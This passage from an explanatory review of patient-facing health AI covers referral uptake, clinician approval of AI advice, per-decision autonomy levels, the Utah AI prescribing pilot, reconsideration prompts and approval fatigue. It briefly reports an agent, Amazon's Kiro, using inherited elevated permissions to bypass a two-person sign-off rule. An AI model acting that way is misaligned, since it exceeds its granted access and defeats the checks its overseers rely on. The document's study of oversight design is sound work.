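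| List of crisis services (Jaroszewski and colleagues) | Self-reported use | 16–40% |
| The same list with answers to objections (Jaroszewski and colleagues) | Self-reported use | 21–49% |
| Helpline button after general advice (Van der Burgt) | Click | 36% |
| Repeated automatic prompts (Coppersmith and colleagues) | Self-reported use | 0 of 36 people |

A *u* of 0.1 to 0.4 seems more realistic than the 0.5 assumed earlier when a referral leaves the patient to make contact, especially after subtracting people who would have gone anyway. With *u* = 0.3, the threshold for referring her rises only from 1.2% to 1.3%, but the same referral prevents much less harm.

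A case summary from the AI can also help patients follow a referral. Without one, a patient who has already typed her story may give up if she has to repeat it to a receptionist and then a nurse, and a confused patient may repeat it wrongly. But the summary can pass the AI's mistakes to the clinician, who may read it before hearing from the patient. The patient should therefore see the summary, correct it and agree to its use.

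Consent also matters because some patients will stop using certain words if they learn that those words make a stranger call them. Coppersmith and colleagues discuss this risk for studies in which staff telephone participants who report suicidal intent, and cite mixed evidence on whether people change their answers. The reaction would presumably be stronger among the Koko users who feared the police. Except in an emergency, it seems better to offer a handoff as a choice ("shall I ask the midwife to ring you before noon?") than to carry it out unannounced.

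### Advice that a clinician approves first

In the last design, a clinician checks the AI's advice before the patient sees it, so she doesn't have to decide whether it needs a second opinion. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of AMIE, Google's experimental diagnostic chatbot, that works this way. It collects the patient's history, asks further questions to choose between the most likely diagnoses, and gives her a summary to correct. A second program checks each reply before she sees it and rewrites any that contain a personal diagnosis or recommendation.

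AMIE then drafts a medical note and a message to the patient. A primary care doctor reads both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges to speak to the patient. The doctor can do this later, without watching the conversation live.

Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. A group of early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants (NPs and PAs) took histories under the same ban on giving advice. AMIE kept to the ban in 90% of consultations, about as often as the NPs and PAs (92%) and more often than the doctors (72%). It asked about 64% of the warning signs that examiners considered important, compared with 40% and 52% for the clinician groups. Its first diagnosis was right in 82% of cases, compared with 53% for the doctors and 63% for the NPs and PAs. Vedadi and colleagues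 think the study probably underestimates the clinicians, who were working in an unfamiliar way.

The approval step worked less well. The supervising doctors sent AMIE's message, edited or not, in 93% of scenarios, but independent doctors rated their decision favourably in only half. The usual criticism was that the supervising doctors had not edited the notes properly. Their edits improved the diagnosis in 7% of scenarios and made it worse in 22%. A supervising doctor can therefore over-rely on the AI by approving a poor plan, or under-rely on it by changing a correct diagnosis. Approval is valuable because it gives the patient an accountable clinician, but it doesn't reliably improve the advice.

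The study couldn't show how many patients would drop out, because its patients were actors who stayed to the end. The symptom checker studied by Marecka and colleagues gives some idea. Only 54% of people who started the chat version reached a recommendation, compared with 73% for the questionnaire, which took about half as long. If a clinician must approve the advice, patients who leave halfway get none, and those who finish still have to wait and may ask another chatbot in the meantime.

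The ban on individual advice in this version of AMIE also covers referrals. Read strictly, it would stop AMIE from telling a woman with signs of pre-eclampsia to go to hospital until a doctor had signed the message, which is a dangerous delay in an emergency. A real service would need an exception that lets urgent referrals go out immediately.

This design needs doctors' time, which limits how widely it could be used. Reviewing an AMIE case took about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. But Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that ChatGPT Health has no clinician between it and the user, and it reportedly has about 40 million users a day. Spending five minutes reviewing one conversation for each of them would take more than 400,000 doctors working eight hours a day. Clinician approval is more realistic for a hospital's own patients, or for a short list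 of decisions such as changing a prescription.

### When there is no clinician to go to

All five designs assume that a clinician is available and that the patient can afford one. In the invented example at the start of this section, 80% of patients could get a suitable appointment and *u* was 27%. If only 10% could, because the rest lacked insurance, transport or time off work, *u* would fall to about 3%. Persuading every patient that the referral is right would then raise *u* only to 5%, whereas getting half of patients a suitable appointment would raise it to 17% without changing the referral's wording.

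Poorer patients seem at least as willing as richer ones to follow a referral. *Health Information Seeking From an Intelligent Web-Based Symptom Checker* surveyed users of Buoy, an American symptom checker. People with incomes above $50,000 were less likely than poorer users to intend to discuss its recommendations with a professional, and Black and Latino users were more likely to intend this than white users. Users with a regular doctor or clinic were also more likely to intend it (odds ratio 1.37). The survey didn't record who managed to get an appointment. But if poorer patients see a clinician less often despite being at least as willing, a more forceful warning wouldn't address the cause.

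A system can ask what is keeping the patient from getting care and suggest an option that avoids the problem. For a question about a medicine, a pharmacist may be enough and usually gives advice for free. A nurse helpline can help a woman who can't leave her children, and some clinics set their fees by income. In the United States, most hospitals must examine and stabilise an emergency patient even if she can't pay, although they can bill her later. A patient who is afraid of the cost may not know this. The referral should name a particular place that is open and give the likely price, because "see a healthcare provider" won't help someone who has already failed to find care. A telephone number won't help everyone either, since 14% of those in the Koko trial who were reluctant to use crisis services said they had no phone.

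If no route works, the system has to choose between repeating the referral and helping the patient manage without a clinician for now. Helping the woman with high blood pressure might mean explaining how to measure it correctly, which readings and symptoms mean she must go to hospital whatever the cost, and which common painkillers to avoid. But such help may lead some patients to never see a clinician.

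The trade-off can be estimated for patients who do need a clinician. Let *s* be the share of a visit's benefit that interim help provides, and *d* the fall in *u* that it causes. Interim help gives *s* to everyone who stays at home, a share 1 − *u* + *d* of the patients, while each deterred patient loses the full benefit of a visit. It does more good than harm when

*s* > *d* ÷ (1 − *u* + *d*).

Suppose interim help deters a third of the patients who would otherwise see a clinician. For patients with good access and *u* = 0.45, *d* is 0.15, and the help has to be worth more than 21% of a visit. For patients with almost no access and *u* = 0.03, *d* is 0.01, and the help has to be worth only about 1% of a visit. So a rule that the AI should only say "see a doctor" may be defensible for patients who have a doctor, but it is very hard to defend for those who don't. The system should still tell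 them plainly that they need a clinician, and ask the next day whether they have found one.

Remote approval could give these patients some of the access to doctors they lack, since a doctor who needs 40% less time per case can see about two thirds more people. It would suit the woman's question about calcium tablets, but her headache requires someone to measure her blood pressure, test her urine and, if necessary, deliver the baby in person.

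## Choosing how much the AI may do

The pregnant woman with high blood pressure could reasonably let an AI manage her calcium tablets but want her gynaecologist to make every decision about a severe headache. To allow this, the system must let her set the AI's autonomy separately for each kind of decision. A single setting for the whole app would give the AI either too much control over decisions about the headache or too little over the tablets.

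### The parts of an autonomy setting

Whoever designs an autonomy setting has to decide six things. The right-hand column gives invented answers for the calcium tablets.

| Part | What it fixes | Calcium tablets |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Where the level applies | The daily dose, but no other medicine |
| Levels offered | The options on the screen | L0 to L3 |
| Default | The level until somebody changes it | L1 |
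| Ceiling | The highest level she may select | L3 up to 1000 mg a day, L2 above that |
| Who may change it | Whose approval a change needs | She changes the level, her midwife the ceiling |
| Undo | What she can reverse, and for how long | Any new dose, until the next tablet is due |

*Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (2025) suggests letting users set separate levels of autonomy for each stage of looking for health information, from identifying what information they need through to making the decision. At the earliest stage, an agent with little autonomy waits for a question, while one with more autonomy suggests topics that might interest the user. But with four stages and ten kinds of decision, a patient would face 40 settings, which is too many for someone who is exhausted to work through.

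A patient will probably keep the default level, so the default may matter more than the range of levels on offer. If the default is L3, a patient who never opens the settings has delegated her decisions without choosing to. If it is L1, she has to do something before the AI acts for her, but some people who would benefit from more help will never discover that they can get it.

The system can delete a record of a tablet but can't take back one the patient has swallowed, so for physical actions, undo has to be a delay during which she can cancel. In the Delft story, the woman could stop the Virtual Doctor's decision before the system carried it out. A delay of a few hours does no harm with calcium but could be dangerous with a treatment the patient needs at once.

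### Changing the level during use

In robotics, variable autonomy means that a machine's autonomy can change while it is working, ranging from complete human control to full independence. In *Let Me Take Over*, Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) recommend variable autonomy for AI systems in general as a way to keep people in meaningful control. They classify designs by which aspects of autonomy change, who changes them, how, why and when. With the calcium sensor, for example, the AI's permission to alter the dose or its access to her data could change. The change could come in steps, such as from L2 to L3, or gradually, by widening the range of doses the AI may choose from. It could be made to prevent a problem or to correct one that has already occurred.

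Either the woman alone can change the level, or the system can change it too. Suppose the sensor gives an implausible reading at three in the morning, while she is asleep, and the AI drops from L3 to L2 and sends her two options. Methnani and colleagues stress that whoever receives control must be capable, available and authorised to use it, and that a reply isn't guaranteed. Every automatic drop in autonomy therefore needs a fallback, such as keeping the last dose or calling the midwife. Almost any fallback will do until morning for a calcium tablet, but if the reading suggests pre-eclampsia, the system shouldn't wait for her answer.

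Methnani and colleagues think it desirable for a system to start a transfer of control when the person in charge is unresponsive or under extreme stress. This seems to conflict with the advice of Kim and colleagues, who treat a patient's stress as a reason for more care before she hands control to the AI. They probably have different situations in mind. A moving machine may have to take over because nobody else can act in time. A stressed patient choosing a delivery date usually has days to decide, and a clinician can take over the decision or make it with her.

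Kim and colleagues also recommended variable autonomy, and wanted the patient and clinician to agree on the level for high-risk decisions. They note that the level of autonomy also determines how responsibility is shared, which is a good argument for agreement. If a woman lets the AI set her delivery date, her gynaecologist still has to deliver the baby and answer for the result, so if she chose the level alone, she would commit the gynaecologist to an arrangement they had no say in. Agreeing on the level also gives her a chance to hear about the AI's limits before she delegates. However, a clinician who dislikes AI might refuse anything above L1, and then somebody has to decide whose view prevails.

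Relatives may also help choose the AI's level of autonomy. *Rethinking Health Agents* describes a fictional 16-year-old with kidney disease whose parent asks a chatbot for low-salt meal plans. The plans suit neither the family's budget nor the boy's school day, and his clinicians never see them. The paper recommends matching the AI's autonomy to the patient's age, the difficulty of the task and each person's role. In practice, the parent might be able to lower the level but not raise it, and the son could gain more control as he got older.

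### Confirmation, undo or full automation

*Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) describes a study in which people tried three settings of a system that recognised a medicine, reminded the user to take it and recorded the dose. In one, the user started the recognition and had to confirm the result before the system recorded it. In another, the system recorded the dose automatically and then offered an undo button. The third was fully automatic, with no routine confirmation or undo, though it still warned about a wrong medicine.

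You and Zhou recruited 53 people, of whom 32 completed all three versions. With each version, participants took a medicine on time, responded late to a reminder, and picked up the wrong container. The containers were empty or held placebos. They varied the order of the versions but not of the tasks.

| | Confirmation | Automatic with undo | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked first (32 people) | 12 | 17 | 3 |
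| User's autonomy and control (27 people) | 3.86 | 4.01 | 3.14 |
| Trust and reliance (27 people) | 3.86 | 4.00 | 3.72 |
| Safety and reassurance (32 people) | 4.22 | 4.09 | 3.22 |
| Overall satisfaction (32 people) | 4.06 | 4.31 | 3.22 |
| Interruption, where higher is worse (32 people) | 3.06 | 3.31 | 2.62 |

All scores run from 1 to 5. People liked full automation least, even though it interrupted them least. The undo version scored slightly better than confirmation on most measures, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

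You and Zhou also interviewed 11 older adults. Five preferred full automation, and three preferred each of the other versions. Confirmation steps protect most users, but people with poor memory, weak sight or a hand tremor said each one was another thing to remember, read and press. Others found full automation convenient. Three of the five still wanted to confirm exceptions, such as a possible wrong medicine or a change of dose.

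The interviews don't fit the rankings very well. Only three of the 32 people who tried every version ranked full automation first, so at least two of the five interviewees either weren't among the 32 or gave a different answer in the questionnaire. The numbers are too small to show how many older people want full automation, but they suggest that offering only the most popular version would make the system harder to use for some of the people who need it most.

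Those people may also be the least likely to notice the system's mistakes. For example, someone who can't read the screen won't see that it has recorded the wrong tablet. You and Zhou measured how people felt about the three versions, not whether they relied on wrong output, so the study can't show whether confirmation or undo reduces over-reliance. A participant could find the undo button reassuring but never use it to correct a mistake.

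The ratings are also a poor guide to how much control people had. Participants agreed more strongly that they could confirm decisions in advance when using the undo version (4.21) than when using the version that asked them to confirm (3.96). You and Zhou did not test that small difference for significance, and it may be due to chance. The control score for full automation was low partly because the questionnaire asked whether people could confirm and undo actions, and that version let them do neither.

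To measure reliance, researchers would make the system misread some containers and count how many wrong records patients left uncorrected. The result is hard to predict. A patient who takes four tablets a day produces 1,460 records a year. If the system gets 1% of them wrong and she has to confirm each one, she will approve 99 correct records for every mistake, and may soon tap without looking. An undo option would spare her the confirmation taps, but to catch mistakes she would still have to read a message that is almost always right.

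### Matching the setting to the task

You and Zhou propose choosing between these options based on how routine an action is and how severe the consequences of an error would be. The table adds an example to each of their four recommendations.

| | Low severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Automate with clear feedback: a reminder to take a tablet on time | Automate with immediate undo or review: recording a late or missed dose |
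| Not routine | Automate with review or an explanation: moving a vitamin reminder for a holiday | Ask for explicit confirmation first: changing a prescribed dose |

None of the three tasks in the study was both unusual and minor, so the holiday example is hypothetical. Participants' views only loosely matched the rest of the table. Full automation was most popular for reminders, with 25 votes. Participants split evenly on recording routine doses, with 18 votes for full automation and 18 for confirmation, which is a good reason to let users choose, at least for this task.

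The table needs a third factor, whether the action can be reversed. A diabetic patient's insulin injection is routine, but a mistake could kill her. Under the table's scheme, the injection would be automated with immediate undo, but an injection can't be undone. An irreversible action with severe consequences needs either a check beforehand, however routine it is, or strict limits on the dose the system can give.

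A system can also ask for confirmation only when it detects a risk. *Autonomy Matters* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in an experiment with 450 people, though it concerned privacy, not health. Each participant supplied personal information and then had an AI agent speak for them in a group chat about work or a family trip. Some agents asked before sending every message, some never asked, and some asked only when a message seemed to contain sensitive information. The agents also differed in personalisation. Some used no personal information, some used it regardless of the participant's privacy preferences, and some used only what the participant was willing to share.

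Personalisation that ignored people's preferences increased their privacy concerns and reduced their trust in the agent and their willingness to use it. These effects were smaller when the agent asked only about sensitive messages than when it asked about all of them, probably because the occasional questions made people feel more in control.

A health agent could work the same way, reordering ordinary tablets by itself but asking about anything that might affect a pregnancy. Patients would get fewer questions and might read them more carefully. But the AI has to recognise the risky cases, and it would act on any it misses without asking. Like You and Zhou's study, the experiment measured people's attitudes. It didn't show that people stopped the messages they should have.

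### How much patients want AI to decide

Surveys give a better idea of what the wider public would accept, although they mostly cover AI in the health system, not AI that patients run themselves. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults from June 2026. For each of eight tasks, respondents chose whether AI should work alone, work with final human review, or have no part. For translation, 26% would let AI work alone and another 52% wanted human review. For decisions on insurance claims, only 5% would let AI work alone and 46% wanted it to have no part. On a separate question, 60% were uncomfortable with AI in their own diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable.

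Richer people were more willing to use AI. Among upper-income adults, 86% were open to AI handling prescription refills, alone or with human review, compared with 59% of lower-income adults. So the people who might gain most from a cheap substitute for a doctor's visit were less willing to accept one. A provider shouldn't assume that patients with poor access to care want a higher level of AI autonomy, even if they end up using it.

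European patients seem somewhat more favourable towards AI. The European Patients' Forum's *What do patients think about AI in healthcare?* (2026) reports on 874 responses to a questionnaire it sent to its members and others in 2025. Of the respondents, 54% would be comfortable with AI diagnosing diseases, but only 42% with AI recommending medicines or changes in treatment. If an AI and a doctor disagreed, 51% would ask another doctor and about 3% would side with the AI. These respondents belong to or follow patient organisations, so they may know and care more about AI than most patients do.

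They disagreed about how much control patients should have. 38% accepted AI for background tasks but wanted a right to refuse it in medical decisions. Another 30% wanted patients to have full control over every use, including scheduling, and 29% trusted AI as long as professionals oversaw the final decisions. If each person gave one answer, as the totals suggest, about two thirds wanted at least the option of L0 for medical decisions, which a system offering only L1 to L3 would not provide.

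Many patients don't feel they have such a choice. Gleeson (2026), in *53% of US adults feel they have no say*, reports another Pew survey in which 53% of American adults felt they had little or no control over the use of AI in their healthcare. In the European survey, 22% weren't sure whether AI had played a part in their care. Patients have to be told about an AI system before they can choose its level of autonomy. Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, reports that 72% think it extremely or very important that their doctor or other provider tells them.

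### Who sets the ceiling

Most of these patients want limits on what AI may decide, but the surveys don't establish who should set them. The patient, her clinician, the company or hospital that provides the system, or a regulator could do so, and each knows something the others don't.

| Who sets it | What they know best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Her wishes, and how tiring decisions are for her | She often can't tell when the AI is wrong |
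| Clinician | Her medical history and the decision itself | Little time, and little data on the AI's errors |
| Provider | How the AI performs in tests and in use | It profits from use, but also fears lawsuits |
| Regulator | Results from many products | Slow, and one rule covers very different patients |

One solution is to let the regulator, the company and the clinician each set a limit, and apply the lowest. If the regulator and company allow L3 for calcium tablets but her midwife allows only L2, the woman can choose up to L2. This prevents any single careless party from letting the AI do too much. But all three are more likely to be blamed for an AI's mistake than for help that a patient never received, so they may set their limits too low. If each independently blocks L3 for 20% of the patients who would benefit from it, about 49% of those patients lose it.

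It therefore seems better to divide responsibility for setting the AI's limits. A regulator could bar the AI from making certain decisions, and the provider could use measured error rates to limit its autonomy in others. The clinician could then adjust that limit for a particular patient and give a reason. The patient would choose any level of autonomy within the limit, and could set a lower limit while she is well, in case she is tempted to delegate more when she is ill.

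### Letting the AI act alone only on defined cases

A ceiling for a whole kind of decision is still crude, because it applies equally to easy and difficult cases. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting individual cases. Some go to the AI alone, some to a clinician alone, and some to a clinician who sees the AI's prediction. The delegation criteria cover the type of task, the patient's clinical context, how critical the decision is, the AI's confidence, and the known weaknesses of the AI and of humans.

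One example is an AI that classifies tissue samples from the large bowel as normal or as one of four kinds of abnormal. Samples from the wrong part of the body and blurred images go straight to a pathologist. Abnormal results also go to a pathologist, even if the AI is confident, because the patient may have cancer. The AI can report a sample alone only if it looks clearly normal and nothing in the patient's history casts doubt on that.

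This leaves the AI with less independence than the word "autonomous" implies. Jia and colleagues say that large-bowel samples make up 10% of a laboratory's requests and that 30–40% of those samples are normal. The AI could therefore handle at most 3–4% of the laboratory's requests alone. That could still save pathologists a useful amount of time, and the limits are specific enough for someone to check whether the AI keeps to them.

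The woman's AI could use similar criteria. It might adjust her calcium dose on its own if the sensor is working, the new dose is within a range her midwife has approved, and she reports no new symptoms. It would refer a severe headache directly to a clinician, and help her and her gynaecologist compare delivery dates. She could choose L3 for calcium, but it would apply only on days when all three conditions were met. This protects her without judging whether she is too tired or anxious to delegate. However, the AI may not know about a symptom unless she mentions it. Jia and colleagues consider image analysis more suitable for delegation than intensive care, where patients' conditions vary and change quickly. A complicated pregnancy has some of the same problems.

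Clinicians seem to want tight limits of this kind. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 136 American prescribers about AI that issues prescriptions without a clinician's approval. No more than about 5% supported it for any type of new prescription, even for low-risk drugs. Support was highest for refills of low-risk drugs, at 23.5% for patients without medical complications and 14% for those with them. Most would not permit autonomous prescribing unless the AI referred cases to a clinician when its confidence was low. LaRocco and colleagues argue that an AI that met their safety conditions would be more like a closely supervised support tool than an independent agent.

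Regulators in Utah have gone further than most of these prescribers would. The state already had a pilot in which an AI renews prescriptions for any of 192 drugs. In October 2026 it began another with the company Nolla Health, whose AI can issue new acne prescriptions (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

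In effect, the AI moves from L2 to L3 after the hundredth patient. The state and the company chose the higher level without asking the patients, and a patient who wants a doctor's approval first would have to go elsewhere or happen to be among the first 100. This is easier to accept because acne treatments are fairly routine, most mistakes would be minor, and a patient can stop using a cream.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the pilot to 12 months unless the parties extend it. It describes the arrangement as relief from certain rules, not an endorsement of the AI. Patients who suffer physical harm can still sue under any law the agreement doesn't waive.

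The early reviews can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If they find none in 500, it could still be as high as 0.6%. These figures assume that physicians spot every serious error, but the experience of the doctors who supervised AMIE's messages suggests they may miss some.

Checking a random sample of cases each week is a slow way to find rare mistakes. Suppose the AI treats 1,000 patients a week and makes a serious prescribing mistake with two of them, and a physician checks 50 cases at random. The physician has about a 10% chance each week of seeing at least one of these mistakes, so on average about ten weeks would pass, and about 20 patients would receive a wrong prescription, before anyone noticed. Reviewing unusual cases instead of a purely random sample could shorten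 that time, as could asking every patient a few days later whether their skin had reacted badly.

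## Asking patients to reconsider their choice

A reconsideration prompt asks a patient to review the level of autonomy she has chosen for an AI. The Utah pilot loosens supervision of its AI on a fixed schedule, but a patient's own setting usually stays in force until she changes it, even if her reasons for choosing it no longer apply.

### Why a setting goes out of date

A woman with gestational diabetes, a rise in blood sugar that begins in pregnancy, might let an AI plan her meals at L3 in week 26 because a bad plan rarely causes more than one high reading. If she starts insulin in week 31, a meal with too little carbohydrate can then make her blood sugar dangerously low, so a mistake at the same setting could do more harm.

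The AI's tasks can also grow. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists ways agents have failed, including by using access granted for one task on others the user never meant it to cover. Amazon's agent Kiro, for instance, inherited an engineer's elevated permissions and bypassed a rule requiring two people to sign off. A meal planner that began to adjust insulin doses would fail in a similar way.

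The change can be harder to notice in conversation. *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026) examined how 15 people used chatbots for health information. Some wondered whether the chatbot had moved from offering information to giving guidance, roughly the step from L1 to L2. Seven found that it took over the conversation even after they had decided what they wanted to use it for. The four first-time users thought they risked over-relying on it unless they regularly stepped back and reminded themselves what it was good for. A reconsideration prompt would provide some of those reminders.

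Patients' trust in AI also changes, often faster than the evidence justifies. An AI that is right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of getting ten decisions in a row right, so a good start is weak evidence of reliability. An AI that is right 95% of the time has a 64% chance of making at least one mistake in 20 decisions, so a patient who gives up at the first mistake will probably soon abandon an excellent system. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cites evidence that people turn away from algorithms after seeing them err. A prompt to reconsider therefore has to address both too much trust and too little. Kim and colleagues wanted regular reassessment partly to win back patients who had lost trust in the AI.

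The check-in comes from Epstein and Gramling, who were writing about doctors and patients. The case for it is that patients often have to choose before they can know what they want. An 80-year-old with diabetes can't tell how strictly she wants to control her blood sugar until she has tried it and felt the benefits and the episodes of low sugar. Her preference is provisional, because she may revise it, and conditional, because it depends on how the treatment goes. Such preferences are least stable when the patient is anxious or the situation is unfamiliar, as is probably true for many people deciding how much to leave to a medical AI.

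Doctors and patients should check periodically that the plan is working and that the patient still wants it. Otherwise a choice meant to be temporary can become permanent by accident, much as patients keep taking medicines that no longer help because nobody reviews them. Doctors can guard against this with a time-limited trial, in which they record the decision as provisional and set a date to review it.

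The argument also applies when an AI asks a patient about its autonomy setting, except that she has to review the AI's work herself, and at L3 she may have seen very little of it. A doctor who checks in, by contrast, can examine the patient and form a view of how the plan is going.

Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Longitudinal Health AI Agents*, apply similar thinking to AI that supports a patient for months. They want the agent to keep adjusting how much initiative it takes as the patient's condition, capacity and goals change, and they reject one-off consent. For example, when a patient has just left hospital after heart failure, the agent would check on her often and give firm directions. As she recovered, it would check less and help her interpret her own readings. Lin and colleagues worry that, over time, always deferring to the patient can overburden her when she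 is tired, and always directing her can weaken her ability to decide.

Their agent would do much of this adjusting itself, although the patient could override it. This is risky when the agent increases its own autonomy. For example, it might take over more decisions because it infers that the patient is exhausted, but guesses about vulnerability are often wrong. It seems safer to let a system lower its own autonomy, with a fallback in place, but require the patient's agreement before any increase.

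### The prompt step by step

Neither group specifies what a prompt should contain. A workable version might run like this:

1. **Trigger.** The system prompts her when a set time has passed, such as four weeks, or when she gets a new diagnosis or treatment, faces a decision with higher stakes, hands over more and more decisions, or has received wrong advice from the AI.
2. **Information.** One screen shows what the setting covers, when she chose it, what the AI has done under it (including its mistakes), and what has changed since.
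3. **Question.** "Who should make this decision from now on?" is fairly neutral. "Do you want to continue?" favours the current setting, and "Are you sure?" suggests that she has made a mistake.
4. **Options.** She can keep the level, lower it, raise it as far as the ceiling, talk to a clinician first, or answer later. The system preselects nothing.
5. **No answer.** The system reminds her once or twice. After a routine prompt it then keeps the setting and tells her clinician. After a prompt about higher stakes it drops to L2, provided that somebody is available to make the decisions the AI was making.
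6. **Limit.** She gets at most one routine prompt a month, and several triggers in the same week produce a single prompt. A serious event can override the limit.

Rising delegation is the hardest trigger to define, because heavy use and quick acceptance don't always mean over-reliance. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) suggests, as future work, estimating over-reliance as it happens from how long people spend scrutinising an answer and how long they take to accept it.

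A reduction in the AI's autonomy can take effect immediately, while an increase could wait a day, so that a patient doesn't permanently hand over a decision after a bad evening. Some gambling sites similarly let players lower a deposit limit at once but make them wait to raise it. The delay would need an exception for patients who are about to go into hospital and can't manage the decision themselves.

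Limiting how often patients are asked to reconsider matters because people stop reading prompts that come too often. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on how people and AI agents should hand tasks to one another, warns that overseers who get too many verification requests may start to approve them without properly checking. Some patients may also find repeated questions disrespectful.

### Two prompts for the same patient

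The woman with gestational diabetes starts insulin in week 31, which triggers a prompt. By then the AI has planned 105 meals, three a day for five weeks. The table shows two prompts she might get, with invented figures.

| | Prompt about satisfaction | Prompt with her record |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "The AI has planned your meals for five weeks. Are you happy with this?" | "You have started insulin. Who should plan your meals from now on?" |
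| Evidence | None | High readings after 12 of 105 meals, 4 of them because the AI misjudged the carbohydrates. In the last week she planned her own meals, high readings after 6 of 21 |
| Options | "Yes" or "Change settings" | The AI plans; it suggests three meals and she picks; she plans and can ask it for a carbohydrate count; she asks the diabetes nurse first; she answers later |

She will probably answer yes to the first prompt and mean it. She delegated her meals so that she could stop thinking about food, and the AI has let her do that. Over-reliance reduces her satisfaction only if she notices the AI's mistakes, and a slightly high reading isn't painful. If she had a 10% chance of noticing each of the AI's four mistakes, there would be a 66% chance that she noticed none. The interviewee in the Delft study who wanted to do as little as possible might well give the same answer for the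 same reason. A prompt about satisfaction is therefore least likely to persuade the patient for whom Kim and colleagues designed the safeguard to change her setting.

The second prompt gives her a reason to think again, but it doesn't show that she should take back the meal planning. High readings followed 11% of the meals the AI planned and 29% of those she planned herself. She might sensibly leave ordinary meals at L3 and have the nurse decide how to fit them around the insulin. The share of patients who lower their setting is therefore a bad measure of whether a prompt works.

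Showing her only the four mistakes would be misleading, and could realistically make her reject a planner that does better than she does. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled studies of AI second opinions in which people failed to use good advice more often than they followed bad advice, and with more serious consequences.

The record-based prompt also requires a record of the AI's past errors in the patient's own care. Her blood sugar meter makes this possible because it gives an independent result soon after each meal. A woman who takes calcium tablets gets no such feedback, and a woman choosing a delivery date decides only once, so neither has a record to look at. For those decisions, the prompt could give the AI's error rate in other patients, if the provider has measured it, or refer the woman to a clinician.

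### What people do when software asks again

Kim and colleagues did not test their prompt, and Lin and colleagues illustrate their framework with hypothetical patients. Recent computer-science preprints don't seem to include a trial of such a prompt in AI for patients, though the medical literature may. For now, the closest evidence comes from phones and coding tools.

In *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!*, Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues (2015) followed 23 Android users for 22 days. After recording how the users' apps behaved for a week, they gave the users a control panel for deciding which personal data each app could read. Nearly everyone tried it, and 15 people restricted at least one app. But by the end of their first week with the panel, fewer than one in ten opened it on a given day.

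For the last eight days, participants also got a daily full-screen message showing how many apps had read their location, contacts, calendar or call log, and how often. Participants opened the control panel after 53 of the 125 messages (42%), chose to keep sharing after 31 (25%) and ignored 41 (33%). Fourteen people restricted something within ten minutes of a message. Five people who had restricted nothing in the week without messages restricted something once the messages began.

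The study had no control group, but usage had nearly stopped before the messages began, so the messages very likely caused it to pick up again. The numbers in the messages seem to have mattered, since all eight interviewed participants said the count of how often apps had read their data caught their attention, and people were more likely to open the settings when the count was higher. This favours prompts that show patients what the AI has done over prompts that ask how they feel about it.

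Each participant was due to get a second message about the same kind of data four days after the first. Responses to the 41 messages of each kind changed considerably.

| Response | First message | Second message |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the control panel | 23 | 11 |
| Chose to keep sharing | 5 | 12 |
| Ignored it | 13 | 18 |

Almuhimedi and colleagues think the second message had less effect because preferences don't change in four days. Some people had also just updated their settings and had little left to change. Either way, repeating the message that soon achieves little. The researchers leave open whether such messages would keep working over a longer period.

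Participants' answers also did not always reflect their preferences. One participant kept sharing because the message arrived while she was at work, and said she would otherwise have changed the setting. Another was confused when a message covered his running app during a run, and dismissed it. A patient who taps "keep" may likewise only want to dismiss the prompt, so a system shouldn't record that tap as informed consent. Almuhimedi and colleagues recommend adding a "remind me later" button and letting people choose when and how often they get the messages.

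Only 17 of the 125 messages, about one in seven, led directly to a restriction. If monthly prompts about AI autonomy led to changes at the same rate, a patient would make about one change every seven months. Gestational diabetes usually lasts three or four months, so a prompt when this woman starts insulin is likely to be much more useful than a monthly one.

Even that rate may be too optimistic for a neutral prompt, because the researchers wanted people to review their settings. They highlighted the button that opened the control panel and worded the alternative ("keep sharing my location") to stress what the person would lose. Blocking a weather app from reading a phone's location has almost no drawback, whereas a patient who lowers the AI from L3 has to do more of the work. The participants were also young, with a median age of 23, and nobody checked whether their new settings were better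 for them. The finding that applies best to patients is that a message can bring people back to a setting they have forgotten. iPhones have used such messages since 2014, occasionally asking users whether an app should still have access to their location in the background.

### Habit and growing trust

Instead of occasionally asking patients to reconsider their setting, an AI could ask for approval before every action, but people quickly get used to such requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to run a command. Most commands are safe, so careful users would also have a high approval rate.

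A controlled test gives a better idea of how carefully people read the requests. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after answering 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most approvals with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers also had little to lose, because the projects were not their own. A patient may take more care over her own body, but she may also be less able than a programmer to recognise a dangerous request.

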